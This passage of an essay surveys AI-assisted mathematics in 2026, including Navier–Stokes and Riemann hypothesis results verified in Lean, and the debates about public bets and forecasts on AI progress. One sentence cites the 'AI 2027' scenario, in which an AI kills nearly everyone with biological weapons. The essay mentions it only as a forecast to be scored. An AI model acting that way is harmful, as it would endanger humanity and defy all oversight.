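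Finding papers that Bloom had missed was useful, but it wasn't what Weil had announced. A proof of an open problem is good evidence that a model didn't copy its answer, but only if someone has checked that the problem is open. The episode also supports a warning that a group of mathematicians gave policymakers in the Leiden Declaration, a statement on AI issued in June 2026. According to The Next Web, they wrote "Don't believe the hype", because technology companies have a commercial incentive to overstate what their products can do.

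Models solved Erdős problems some months after Weil's mistake, which was not evidence that they couldn't. *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) describes solutions that Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate, and his collaborator obtained with AI. Some of these solutions used techniques already in the literature.

### Known techniques and counterexamples

Castelvecchi wrote in May 2026 that AI systems were "still mostly rehashing techniques" they had absorbed. The same month Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician, tried ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. *On the mathematical abilities of LLMs* (Logic Matters, 2026) quotes his opinion that a result the model found in under two hours would make "a perfectly reasonable chapter in a combinatorics PhD". Both may have been right, since many PhD chapters apply known techniques to new questions. But universities award PhDs for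 original research, so by then it was hard to maintain that AI couldn't do it.

In August OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. Gowers responded with a more careful claim about AI's limits in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026). He found the results extraordinarily impressive, but noticed that for nearly all the most famous problems AI had solved, it had found a counterexample. One was the Jacobian conjecture, which says that a map built from polynomials has a polynomial inverse whenever a certain determinant is a constant other than zero. A single map that has such a determinant but sends two different points to the same place is enough to refute it. In *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, Schneier (2026) wrote that checking the map was quick and the hard part was finding it among so many possibilities. He attributed the other advances to known techniques that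 experts hadn't thought of using.

Gowers suggested that language models should do well where the best method is to try many ideas until one succeeds, because they know a great deal of mathematics and work very fast. He thought people were better "for the moment" at problems that require digging deeper and deeper until a surprising argument appears. A sign that this had changed would be a proof by methods that are new and surprising but seem natural in hindsight. He admitted that he couldn't define such a proof precisely, but he trusted mathematicians to recognise one.

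Gowers also pointed out that, in strict logic, the word "counterexample" covers far too much. Ivan Vinogradov proved in 1937 that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. This result asserts that there is a number beyond which the rule always holds, so it has the same logical form as a counterexample, yet everyone calls it a theorem. Anyone who says that AI finds only counterexamples therefore has to explain which results would count as something else.

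Gowers dated all this to early August 2026, for readers in "the distant future (a month from now, say)". Headlines omitted this caution. The Next Web reported his statement that models can also prove difficult theorems, but the title of its article, *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*, left that out.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The main one is

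∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*∇<sup>2</sup>*u* + *f*,

where *u* is the fluid's velocity at each point, *p* is its pressure, *ν* is its viscosity and *f* is any force from outside. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can develop a singularity, a place where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, each worth $1 million, and said it would accept a proof of any one of four statements. Two say that a flow with no outside force always stays smooth, and the other two say that some smooth force can make a flow break down.

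It is easy to write down a flow that breaks down and use the equation to work out what force would produce it, but the rules require a smooth force, and this one usually isn't. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had found a way to combine infinitely many smooth flows into one with a singularity, but the combined force was not smooth. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a flow that meets the smoothness condition, a vortex that spirals inward and stretches out like spaghetti. Near the singularity the terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity become enormous, but they cancel so precisely that the remaining force is smooth.

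OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how people and machines divided the work. OpenAI staff began on 1 September after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems. They assigned some groups of AI agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. When one group solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also had another AI program collect each group's most useful findings and pass them on. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents and finished about 88 hours after the start. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), an OpenAI researcher put the computing cost at several million dollars.

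GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A proof in Lean is code, and a program checks that every step follows from the ones before. People still have to confirm that the statement in the code is the one they meant to prove.

Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced solutions to several related problems, found with the help of AI. Quanta Magazine reports that Buckmaster seemed to suggest that OpenAI had benefited from work the two had done using OpenAI's models. OpenAI denied that its staff or agents had seen that work, but couldn't rule out that anonymised data from it had helped improve the models. If that happened, the agents did less on their own than it appeared, though the proof is still just as correct.

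After this result, nobody could reasonably say that AI can't solve a famous research problem. The observation about counterexamples still held, because the proof works by producing one flow that breaks down. The remark about known techniques also held in part, because both AI-assisted teams relied heavily on the method of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal, mathematics' best-known prize, for the work behind that method. But its inventors hadn't managed the last step, and human mathematicians build on earlier methods too. A critic who says that models only recombine known techniques should name a result that they won't reach that way.

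### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous of the Millennium problems concerns the prime numbers. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the function

*ζ*(*s*) = 1 + 1/2<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/3<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/4<sup>*s*</sup> + …,

which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers *s*, including those for which the sum itself makes no sense. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part ½. This limits how irregular the primes can be. If *π*(*x*) is the number of primes up to *x* and li(*x*) is the standard estimate of that number, the hypothesis implies that for every *x* from 2,657 upwards,

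|*π*(*x*) − li(*x*)| < √*x* ln *x* / 8*π*,

where the *π* on the right is the ordinary number 3.14159…. There are 50,847,534 primes up to a billion. The estimate misses by about 1,700, and the formula allows an error of about 26,000.

A single zero in the wrong place would have refuted the hypothesis, but a proof had to rule out all such zeros. In August, Schneier had mentioned an attempt on it by Anthropic's model Claude among results that showed both AI's abilities and its limits. On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had found a proof. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge began in a simpler area of mathematics, then steered the search towards one where he hoped to combine two ideas. He says that Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end.

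He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, two organisations that maintain Lean and its main library of mathematics endorsed it. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians had run the code through several checking programs. The hypothesis takes only a few lines to state in Lean, so people can check what the code proves even though nobody could read all of it.

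"Counterexamples, not proofs" is now out of date as a description of AI's most famous results. Gowers's own version is still true, because it was about August. Alpöge chose the direction, so the proof is weaker evidence of what AI can do alone, despite the title of Romero (2026), *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*. It's also too early to apply Gowers's sign, because nobody can say whether the proof's methods seem natural in hindsight until somebody understands the argument. Alpöge tried to produce a version for human readers, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

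### Whether understanding was always the goal

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medallists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding. They fear that AI companies, by racing to solve famous problems, will produce true statements faster than anyone can learn from them, and that students will lose the problems they would have trained on.

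The medallists do well on two important checks for a justified revision, though their position may sound like a retreat to anyone who remembers hearing that machines would never solve such problems. They concede in their opening sentence that AI can "solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics". And mathematicians had described their goal in the same way long before.

The best-known example is *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, a 1994 essay by the Fields medallist William Thurston. As Collas (2026) recounts in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Thurston asked how mathematicians advance human understanding rather than how they prove theorems. He discussed the four-colour theorem, which two mathematicians had proved in 1976 with a long computer calculation. He thought the controversy over that proof had little to do with doubts about its correctness and reflected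 "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof". He also described how, as a young man, he had proved one theorem after another about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and other mathematicians began to leave the field. Some advised students to avoid it because Thurston was cleaning it out. He came to think that he had given people too many results and too little help in understanding them. The medallists worry that AI will have this effect on all of mathematics.

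Peter Scholze, who signed the statement in September, had said in June that the goal of research is human understanding, according to Universiteit Leiden (2026). AI was already making headlines in mathematics by then, so Thurston's earlier essay is better evidence that mathematicians didn't invent the view to avoid conceding defeat.

The medallists did revise one belief. They wrote that solving a famous problem had until now been "a certain sign of new insights". If an AI system can produce a solution that gives nobody any insight, that sign is no longer reliable. The AI-generated Riemann proof, which came two months later, has so far given nobody any insight.

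Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agreed with much of the statement but didn't sign it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), he explained that some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, while others mainly want to understand and solve problems to get there. He had written about this range of attitudes 25 years earlier. The medallists' view is therefore older than the AI results, but mathematicians never all shared it.

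The profession's institutions also behaved as if results mattered most. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher, agrees in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that mathematics is about understanding, but objects that departments count papers and journals compete for results. He finds it strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. András Juhász, an Oxford professor, complains in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that many recent statements confuse the aims of research with mathematicians' fears for their jobs, though he shares those fears. The fears are a reason to examine the medallists' argument closely, but they don't make it wrong.

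Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replied that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He argues that ideas of understanding have changed before. For instance, the classification of finite simple groups fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb, yet mathematicians still use it. He thinks that if machines can solve celebrated problems with enough computing power, this will show that those problems never required exceptional human ingenuity. Hofstadter drew much the same lesson from chess. Buckmaster also made the comparison with chess, calling September's events "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment" (quoted in De Toffoli and Duede, *After Math*, 2026).

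Nguyen is right that mathematicians rely on theorems they haven't fully digested. But his example also supports the medallists' position, because a group of mathematicians has spent decades writing a shorter and clearer proof of the classification. They wanted to understand this human proof too, so the medallists aren't holding AI to a special standard.

The charge of moving the goalposts doesn't fit the medallists' statement, because in it they don't claim that AI can't solve problems. They do make one claim that could turn out false, which is that ideas conceived by AI would never become "fully alive" unless mathematicians developed them. This claim would be in doubt if an AI system wrote a textbook from which students learned why the Riemann hypothesis is true before any mathematician had worked through the proof.

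### Limits that people still report

Some mathematicians already word their claims about AI so that better models can't refute them. Aaron Pixton of the University of Michigan publishes assessments of how useful language models are in his own research. In August 2025 he found them most useful where he could easily check the output, and noted that it's hard to check whether a mathematical statement is true (Pixton, 2025). A year later, in *Large Language Models in Math* (2026), he described what he now uses them for, made no predictions and referred readers to the earlier version. Comparing the two assessments shows what changed over that year.

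A harder case is *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*, an article Quanta Magazine published in November 2026. An elliptic curve has an equation such as *y*<sup>2</sup> = *x*<sup>3</sup> − 2, and number theorists look for solutions in fractions. One is *x* = 3, *y* = 5, since 25 = 27 − 2. The tangent to the curve at that point meets it again at another solution, *x* = 129/100, *y* = 383/1000, and repeating such constructions gives infinitely many. A curve's rank is the number of independent starting points you need to reach all the solutions in this way, except for at most finitely many special ones. This curve has rank 1.

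Between August and November, AI-assisted searches raised the highest known rank from at least 29 to at least 32, using a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Nobody yet knows whether ranks can grow indefinitely. "Current limits" could therefore mean that AI hasn't settled that question, or that it hasn't found a better way to search.

The first of these is easy to make testable: "By the end of November 2026, no AI system had produced a Lean-checked proof that the ranks of elliptic curves over the rational numbers have an upper limit, or that they don't." A later proof wouldn't make this statement false. Someone who expects the failure to continue should add an end date and say whether a proof would count if a person had guided the system, as Alpöge guided Claude.

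Testing the second claim requires expert judgment. A curve of rank 33 wouldn't refute it, because more computing power might be enough to find one with Elkies's technique. Number theorists would have to agree beforehand on what counts as a new method, then assess each method without knowing whether a person or an AI system had thought of it.

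## Predictions and bets with terms fixed in advance

Number theorists who agree beforehand on what counts as a new method can't quietly change the criterion once they see the result. People who bet on AI or publish forecasts about it take the same precaution by writing down resolution criteria, the terms that decide who wins or whether a forecast came true. They also set a date, because without one, "AI will never do this" and "AI will do this eventually" can stay undecided forever. A judge rules on borderline cases, and even a small stake gives both sides a reason to read the terms closely before they agree.

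The odds also say something about confidence. A person who risks *a* dollars to win *b* will lose money on average unless their chance of winning is at least

*a* / (*a* + *b*).

At even odds this is 50%. For someone who risks $10 to win $1, it is about 91%.

### Five pictures

In June 2022, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw most of the things a prompt mentioned but often combined them wrongly. It might respond to a request for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick by putting the lipstick on the astronaut. The blogger Scott Alexander expected such problems to disappear with a few months of research. A reader, Vitor, replied that DALL-E 2 failed because it had no internal model of the world, and that truly solving the problem seemed "AI-complete", meaning it would take something like human-level AI.

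Alexander's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reprints the terms of the test they agreed on. On 1 June 2025 they would give five prompts to the best image generator they could access and make ten images for each. Besides the astronaut, the prompts described a woman in a library with a key-carrying raven on her shoulder, a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat, a child on a llama with a bell on its tail, and a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball. Each prompt also named a style, such as stained glass. Alexander would win if at least three prompts produced an image correct "in every particular". The loser would pay $100, and the pseudonymous writer Gwern would settle any disagreement.

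Three months later, Alexander announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that he had won. Google's Imagen would not generate pictures of people, so he had asked for robots instead. He counted the cat, llama and basketball pictures as correct, accepting the last because its robot wore a little hat and was "sort of an attempt" at a farmer. After readers protested, Edwin Chen of Surge AI, a company whose staff label data for AI developers, had his labelers judge the pictures. They accepted only the cat. In the llama picture, the bell looked more like a globe. In the other, the basketball was more orange than red and the robot didn't look much like a farmer. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait.

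Here an enthusiast had relaxed a criterion after seeing the result. His readers could point to the words "in every particular" instead of having to argue about whether a hat was close enough to a farmer.

| Date | System | Prompts right, out of five | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3, corrected to 1 | Alexander, then Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
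| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 | Alexander, with Gwern's agreement |

Many forecasters were also too optimistic about the timing. The 85 people who answered Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) put the chance that a model would satisfy Chen in 2023 at 90%, but no model did.

The rule about ten images favoured Alexander. A model that drew each scene correctly only one time in five would still have won him the bet about 99% of the time. Vitor noticed this soon after agreeing to the bet, but wrote that he wouldn't try to withdraw because of it. The rule made no difference to the result, because ChatGPT 4o drew all five scenes correctly on the first try.

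Alexander had opened his account by saying he'd bet that AI would "master image compositionality". In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, agreed that Alexander had won the bet. But he argued that success on five prompts couldn't show mastery, because they had been public for three years and developers might have trained on them. Marcus asked the same model for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and it failed four times in a row. Surge AI had raised a similar doubt in early 2024, when it asked how well the bet measured image understanding.

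Marcus's point about mastery is right, and Alexander published a complicated prompt that the model got wrong. But Vitor offered the bet because he thought the failures of 2022 came from a fundamental weakness, and models overcame those particular failures within the time the bet allowed. The result counts against his forecast more than against his theory. Still, if the five pictures had been wrong in 2025, Alexander's critics would surely have cited them as evidence for the theory, so they should accept the success as some evidence against it.

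### An economist's exams and ten harder tasks

In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT a D for its answers to one of his midterm exams. He then bet the AI researcher Matthew Barnett that no AI would get an A on five out of six of his midterms by January 2029. Within three months GPT-4 got an A on the exam on which ChatGPT had got a D. One exam couldn't settle a bet about six, but Caplan marked the paper himself and published a grade that hurt his side. He had marked students by the same standard for years, which made it harder to invent a new one for a machine, though it is usually unwise to let one party to a bet do the marking.

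Marcus made a far more ambitious bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published the terms on 30 December 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027:

- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and answer questions about it
- do the same for a new novel
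- write engaging obituaries without made-up facts
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a non-expert's description
- write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
- write screenplays good enough for an Oscar
- make a "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber" scientific discovery
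- translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

The books, screenplays and discoveries must involve little or no human help. Brundage can miss only two tasks and still win, so AI must complete at least one of those three. If he loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. If he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. By the formula above, Brundage should accept these odds only if he thinks his chance of winning is about 91% or more. The real stakes are lower, though, because both men promised to donate their own sum whatever happens, and the winner chooses which charity receives his. They also warned readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds, which reflect Brundage's confidence.

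In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance. The bet is still open, and the events of 2026 have helped Brundage. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra translated the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean, and it completed nearly all of ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games when it could keep its notes. Neither result is enough to complete any of the bet's tasks. The proof task, for instance, requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

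The Navier–Stokes solution would be a hard case for the judges. Brundage could offer it as the great discovery, and Marcus could answer that OpenAI's staff had directed the agents, that two mathematicians in Madrid had supplied the central method, or that "scientific" doesn't cover mathematics. Marcus wouldn't be moving the goalposts with any of these answers, because the terms leave the meaning of "little or no human involvement" and "paradigm-shifting" to the judges, who may take months to decide. Bets can be more exact. In *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, one condition is a robot that washes dishes and puts them away without breaking any, in less than 120% of the time a person takes. That is easy to check, but it is harder to write such an exact condition for a good novel.

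### Marcus's test questions

Long before this bet, Marcus had published questions that language models got wrong. In January 2020 he reported that GPT-2 gave the total as five when someone puts two trophies on a table and then adds another. It also continued "I grew up in Hamburg. I speak fluent" with "English". He took the failures as a sign that it was time to "consider investing in different approaches". That August, he and Ernest Davis, who had helped to design the Winograd challenge, published a second set that GPT-3 had got wrong. GPT-3 added "You are now dead" to a story in which a thirsty person with a cold stirs a teaspoon of grape juice into some cranberry juice and drinks it.

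In June 2022 Alexander, in *My Bet*, retested nine of the GPT-2 failures and six of the GPT-3 failures on a newer version of GPT-3. By his count it got between five and seven of the nine right, depending on how strictly one marks, and 4.5 of the six. He predicted that the next models would keep correcting the failures critics found. He also admitted that this wouldn't prove Marcus wrong, because people could fix ELIZA's most embarrassing mistakes without giving it any real intelligence.

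Davis and Marcus replied that Alexander had retested only questions that the old version got wrong, so he could detect improvement but never decline. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, reran their whole set:

| Year | Tests | Success | Failure | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 157 | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| 2022 | 80 | 50% | 40% | 10% |

The objection is sound. A model with an even chance of answering each question correctly would get at least four of six previously failed questions right about a third of the time, without having improved. Some answers also got worse. In 2020, GPT-3 correctly answered that if two of six frogs leave a log and three join, there are seven, but in 2022 the newer version answered five.

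Still, these figures don't establish that the improvement was as slight as Davis and Marcus thought. With so few tests, a measured rise of five points is compatible with a true change anywhere from a fall of about nine points to a rise of about 18. Davis and Marcus also marked the answers themselves, and strictly. One answer about a diner with no soup spoon failed only because it suggested asking for a fork if the restaurant had run out of spoons. The questions were also chosen to be hard. Davis and Marcus said in 2020 that they had first tried them on a game that ran on GPT-3 and dropped those it answered sensibly.

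GPT-4 appeared in March 2023 and answered all 15 of the questions Alexander had used, which were only part of Marcus's full set, according to *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*. One reader of that post suspected that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on such well-known examples. Another reader reworded a couple of them and found that GPT-4 did just as well, which is some evidence against memorisation, but from only two questions.

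Marcus had already explained why he wouldn't accept this as a refutation. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022), he granted that a newer model was more likely to get any given example right. But he and Davis had meant their examples to represent general problems, such as physical reasoning, social reasoning and keeping track of objects, and he saw no sign that anyone had solved those. He said his goalposts hadn't moved since *Rebooting AI*, his 2019 book with Davis, which went to press before they had heard of GPT-2.

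This defence is legitimate, since a class of problems can stay hard after a model has learned a few examples from it. But Marcus would then need to show that new models fail new questions from the class about as often as old models failed the old ones. He did offer Alexander a bet about GPT-4, but its terms were much easier to meet. Marcus would win if he and Davis could find "lots of examples" of failures within a day, which they could do for almost any system that makes occasional mistakes, even one that had improved enormously. The post about GPT-4 proposed a better test, in which Marcus would write questions that made GPT-4 look stupid, and most of them would have to work on GPT-5 too. One commenter went further and said that if a class of problems really stays hard, somebody should be able to build a benchmark on which models keep struggling year after year.

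### Pinker and Alexander

The psychologist Steven Pinker has made fewer checkable predictions than Marcus, and what he did predict is now in dispute. On 20 September 2026 Alexander challenged him to a public debate because he was tired of Pinker's remarks about people who fear that AI will destroy humanity. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined, calling such debates a spectator sport that reduces a complex issue to two sides. Alexander wanted money to depend on the audience's vote, but Pinker answered that bets should concern verifiable predictions, not an audience's opinion. He stood by his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous", but said he had meant the ideas, not the people.

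In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied with a list of Pinker's past statements. He wrote that at each new GPT, Pinker seemed to find it implausible that AI would become more intelligent than it already was. He traced this back to 2019, around the time of GPT-2, and cited remarks from 2022 and 2023. In context, both later remarks are milder than Alexander's summary.

Pinker made the 2022 remark in an exchange on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog. When asked whether each larger GPT would avoid the blunders that Marcus and Davis had found in the previous one, he answered, "Perhaps, though I doubt it". He thought that enormous amounts of text could at best make up for the lack of a model of the world. Pinker's doubt proved wrong for the questions Marcus had published. Alexander also makes a mistake in his letter when he says that GPT-3 couldn't do the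 sum about trophies and GPT-4 could. In his own test of June 2022, the newer GPT-3 had correctly answered "three".

Pinker had added that even if larger models avoided the blunders, this wouldn't show that people use language as GPT does, or that the models were approaching general intelligence, a notion he considers meaningless. Because he said this in advance, he can't have invented it to escape defeat. He also denied that the Marcus and Davis questions were "long bets" on which they had to rest their case, and described them as scientific probes that researchers should keep refining. That is a reasonable way to study how the human mind works, but if the question is what larger models will be able to do, refining the probes after every success makes it hard to say when a prediction has failed. Pinker was more concrete when he wrote that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or to write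 articles or legal briefs because it had no way to represent intentions, and people now use its successors for all three.

The 2023 remark comes from the Harvard Gazette's interview with Pinker, *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?* (2023). Pinker said that ChatGPT, given that Mabel was alive at 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., couldn't determine whether she was alive at noon. Asked what would happen if such systems became much better, perhaps exponentially, he said, "I doubt it will improve exponentially, but it will improve." Alexander quotes the sentence only up to the comma. The omitted half contradicts the charge that Pinker thought AI wouldn't get better. Elsewhere in the interview, he expected absurd mistakes to become rarer but never vanish.

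Whether the first half of Pinker's forecast was wrong depends on the measure. Williams reports that the length of software tasks the best systems can complete in half of their attempts has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three or four months since 2024, which is exponential improvement. A score out of 100 can't grow exponentially for long, however good the system becomes. Pinker named no measure, so neither he nor Alexander can show that the forecast failed or succeeded.

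This reflects a deeper disagreement about intelligence itself. Pinker holds that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander answers that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has a good argument that progress should stop just below the human level. He cites studies showing that different mental abilities correlate in people, other primates and rats, and adds that the models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets. Pinker can accept most of that evidence. He wrote in 2022 that the general factor in human IQ scores is like horsepower, a meaningful quantity that doesn't explain how a car moves.

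Pinker and Alexander could still find something to bet on. Pinker said in 2023 that we "probably always will have" machines that beat people at some challenges and not at others. Alexander could ask him to name a few challenges and a date by which machines still won't beat people at them.

*Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), a longer reply published in November, turned to Alexander's own forecasts. Alexander co-wrote "AI 2027", an April 2025 scenario with one ending in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Pinker pointed out that 2027 was about six weeks away and that Alexander and his co-authors had called it their "modal (most likely) year". He acknowledged that their medians were later. The distinction matters because a forecaster can consider 2027 the most likely single year while giving it only, say, a 15% chance. The passage Pinker quotes also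 dates the killing to mid-2030, so an uneventful 2027 would count against the scenario's earlier steps but would not test its ending.

Pinker's complaint that Alexander has given no dates for human extinction is stronger. Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Without a date, humanity's survival to any given year can't show that the estimate was too high. A bet wouldn't help much, because anyone who bet on extinction and won would not be alive to collect.

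### Forecasts that missed in both directions

Skeptics and enthusiasts have both made forecasts with deadlines that proved wrong. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Williams notes that AI achieved this in July 2025. A miss like this doesn't show that they were bad forecasters. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gave 40 independent events a 2.3% chance each, at least one would happen about 61% of the time. The result does favour anyone who gave a higher figure. If a rival had said 20%, it would shift the odds in the rival's favour by a factor of 0.20/0.023, or nearly nine.

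Williams contrasts the superforecasters with Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author on "AI 2027", who in 2021 wrote a scenario of AI development up to 2026. Williams links to an evaluation of the scenario and judges that it has "held up surprisingly well". That is to Kokotajlo's credit, but a scenario is harder to score than a probability. It contains many connected claims, some of them vague, and a sympathetic reader can focus on the ones that came true. The comparison is also between one person, who drew attention partly because he was right, and the average of a group that the organisers picked beforehand.

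The best-known failed prediction on the enthusiasts' side came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would obviously outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ radiologists. In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He conceded a mistake but also narrowed his claim, since reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job and he had said to stop training radiologists altogether.

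Elon Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million driverless taxis on the road the next year, but it had none. In 2023 he admitted that his forecasts had been too optimistic and called himself "the boy who cried FSD", referring to Tesla's Full Self-Driving software. He showed little sign of having learned from this, because he immediately predicted that the software would drive better than people by the end of that year.

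In June 2022, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, challenged Musk to bet on one of his forecasts about AGI. He later guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. Marcus disputed this too, in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, and the investor Damion Hankejh offered to raise the stake to $10 million. Musk took up neither offer, but this is weak evidence about his confidence, because even a large sum means little to someone so rich, and the challengers gained publicity whether he accepted or not.

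AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists Hinton's forecast and Musk's guess about 2025 among its misses. By September 2026 it had settled five of the 11 forecasts on its list and counted only one, the olympiad gold medal, as correct. The site collects the "loudest public predictions", which tend to be dramatic and near-term, so its 20% success rate may not be typical of AI forecasts in general. Its verdicts also depend on how the forecasts were worded. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, which the site counts as a miss. In October 2025 Amodei said this had come true inside Anthropic and some of the companies it works with. He had never specified whose code he meant, so he could choose the most favourable reading afterwards, much as Alexander had with the robot farmer.

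### What a record of predictions can tell us

Records like these are most useful for judging people, provided the record is complete. To check whether a forecaster is calibrated, you have to group all their forecasts by probability and compare each group with what happened. A handful of famous forecasts isn't enough. Enthusiasts who cite the 2.3% and the trophies, and skeptics who cite the radiologists and the robotaxis, are picking the other side's worst forecasts. Forecasts about AI also tend to be wrong together. Someone who underestimates the general speed of progress will be too low on mathematics, programming and images at once, and it would be wrong to count that as three separate mistakes.

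Whether someone concedes is easier to check, and the people in these disputes conceded in different ways. Alexander withdrew his premature claim of victory when outside judges ruled against him. Vitor kept to terms he had come to think were unfair, and Marcus acknowledged that Alexander had won a bet that Marcus considered stupid. Willingness to concede doesn't make a person's next forecast more accurate, but it does make them worth arguing with, because they have shown that they can accept a result that goes against them.

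Bets are weakest when the terms miss what the two sides disagree about. Vitor wanted to bet on whether machines lacked an internal model of the world, but the bet he made was about five pictures. Any bet on a deep question has to substitute in this way, so it helps to ask both sides in advance what they would conclude if they lost, and to look for other terms if the answer is "nothing".

Someone who thinks that a machine could draw every picture correctly and still understand nothing can't test that view with a bet on its pictures. Marcus can, because he expects the lack of understanding to show. In 2025, after finding half a dozen failures of compositionality in less than an hour, he predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. A few added terms could turn this prediction into a bet. For example, two people who have never published test prompts could each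 spend an hour with the best image generator available on 31 December 2027, and Marcus would win if each found six pictures that a judge ruled clearly wrong.

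## The charge of denial, the experiments behind it and the replies

A skeptic who has lost a bet or made a wrong forecast may still have good reasons to doubt, as Marcus did when he pointed out that five pictures can't show mastery. Some opponents don't address such reasons and instead say the skeptic is in denial.

Someone who accuses a skeptic of denial is claiming that the skeptic is wrong about AI and that fear, pride or dislike stops them from seeing it. Tests of AI can show whether the skeptic is wrong. The skeptic's motives are not evidence of what AI can do, because a frightened person may still be right. Logicians call it the genetic fallacy to conclude that a belief is false because of how a person came to hold it. Anyone who makes the charge therefore has to show that the skeptic is mistaken before explaining the mistake.

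### Essays on AI denialism

Louis Rosenberg, who runs the company Unanimous AI, made the charge in "The rise of AI denialism" on the website Big Think, and similarly in a guest essay for VentureBeat in late 2025. Commentators were saying that progress had slowed, that AI was a financial bubble and that its output was "slop". Rosenberg replied that AI was far more capable than most computer scientists had expected five years earlier. He argued that the public believed the commentators because denial is the first stage of grief and people feared losing their "cognitive supremacy". He called the talk of a bubble "a societal defense mechanism".

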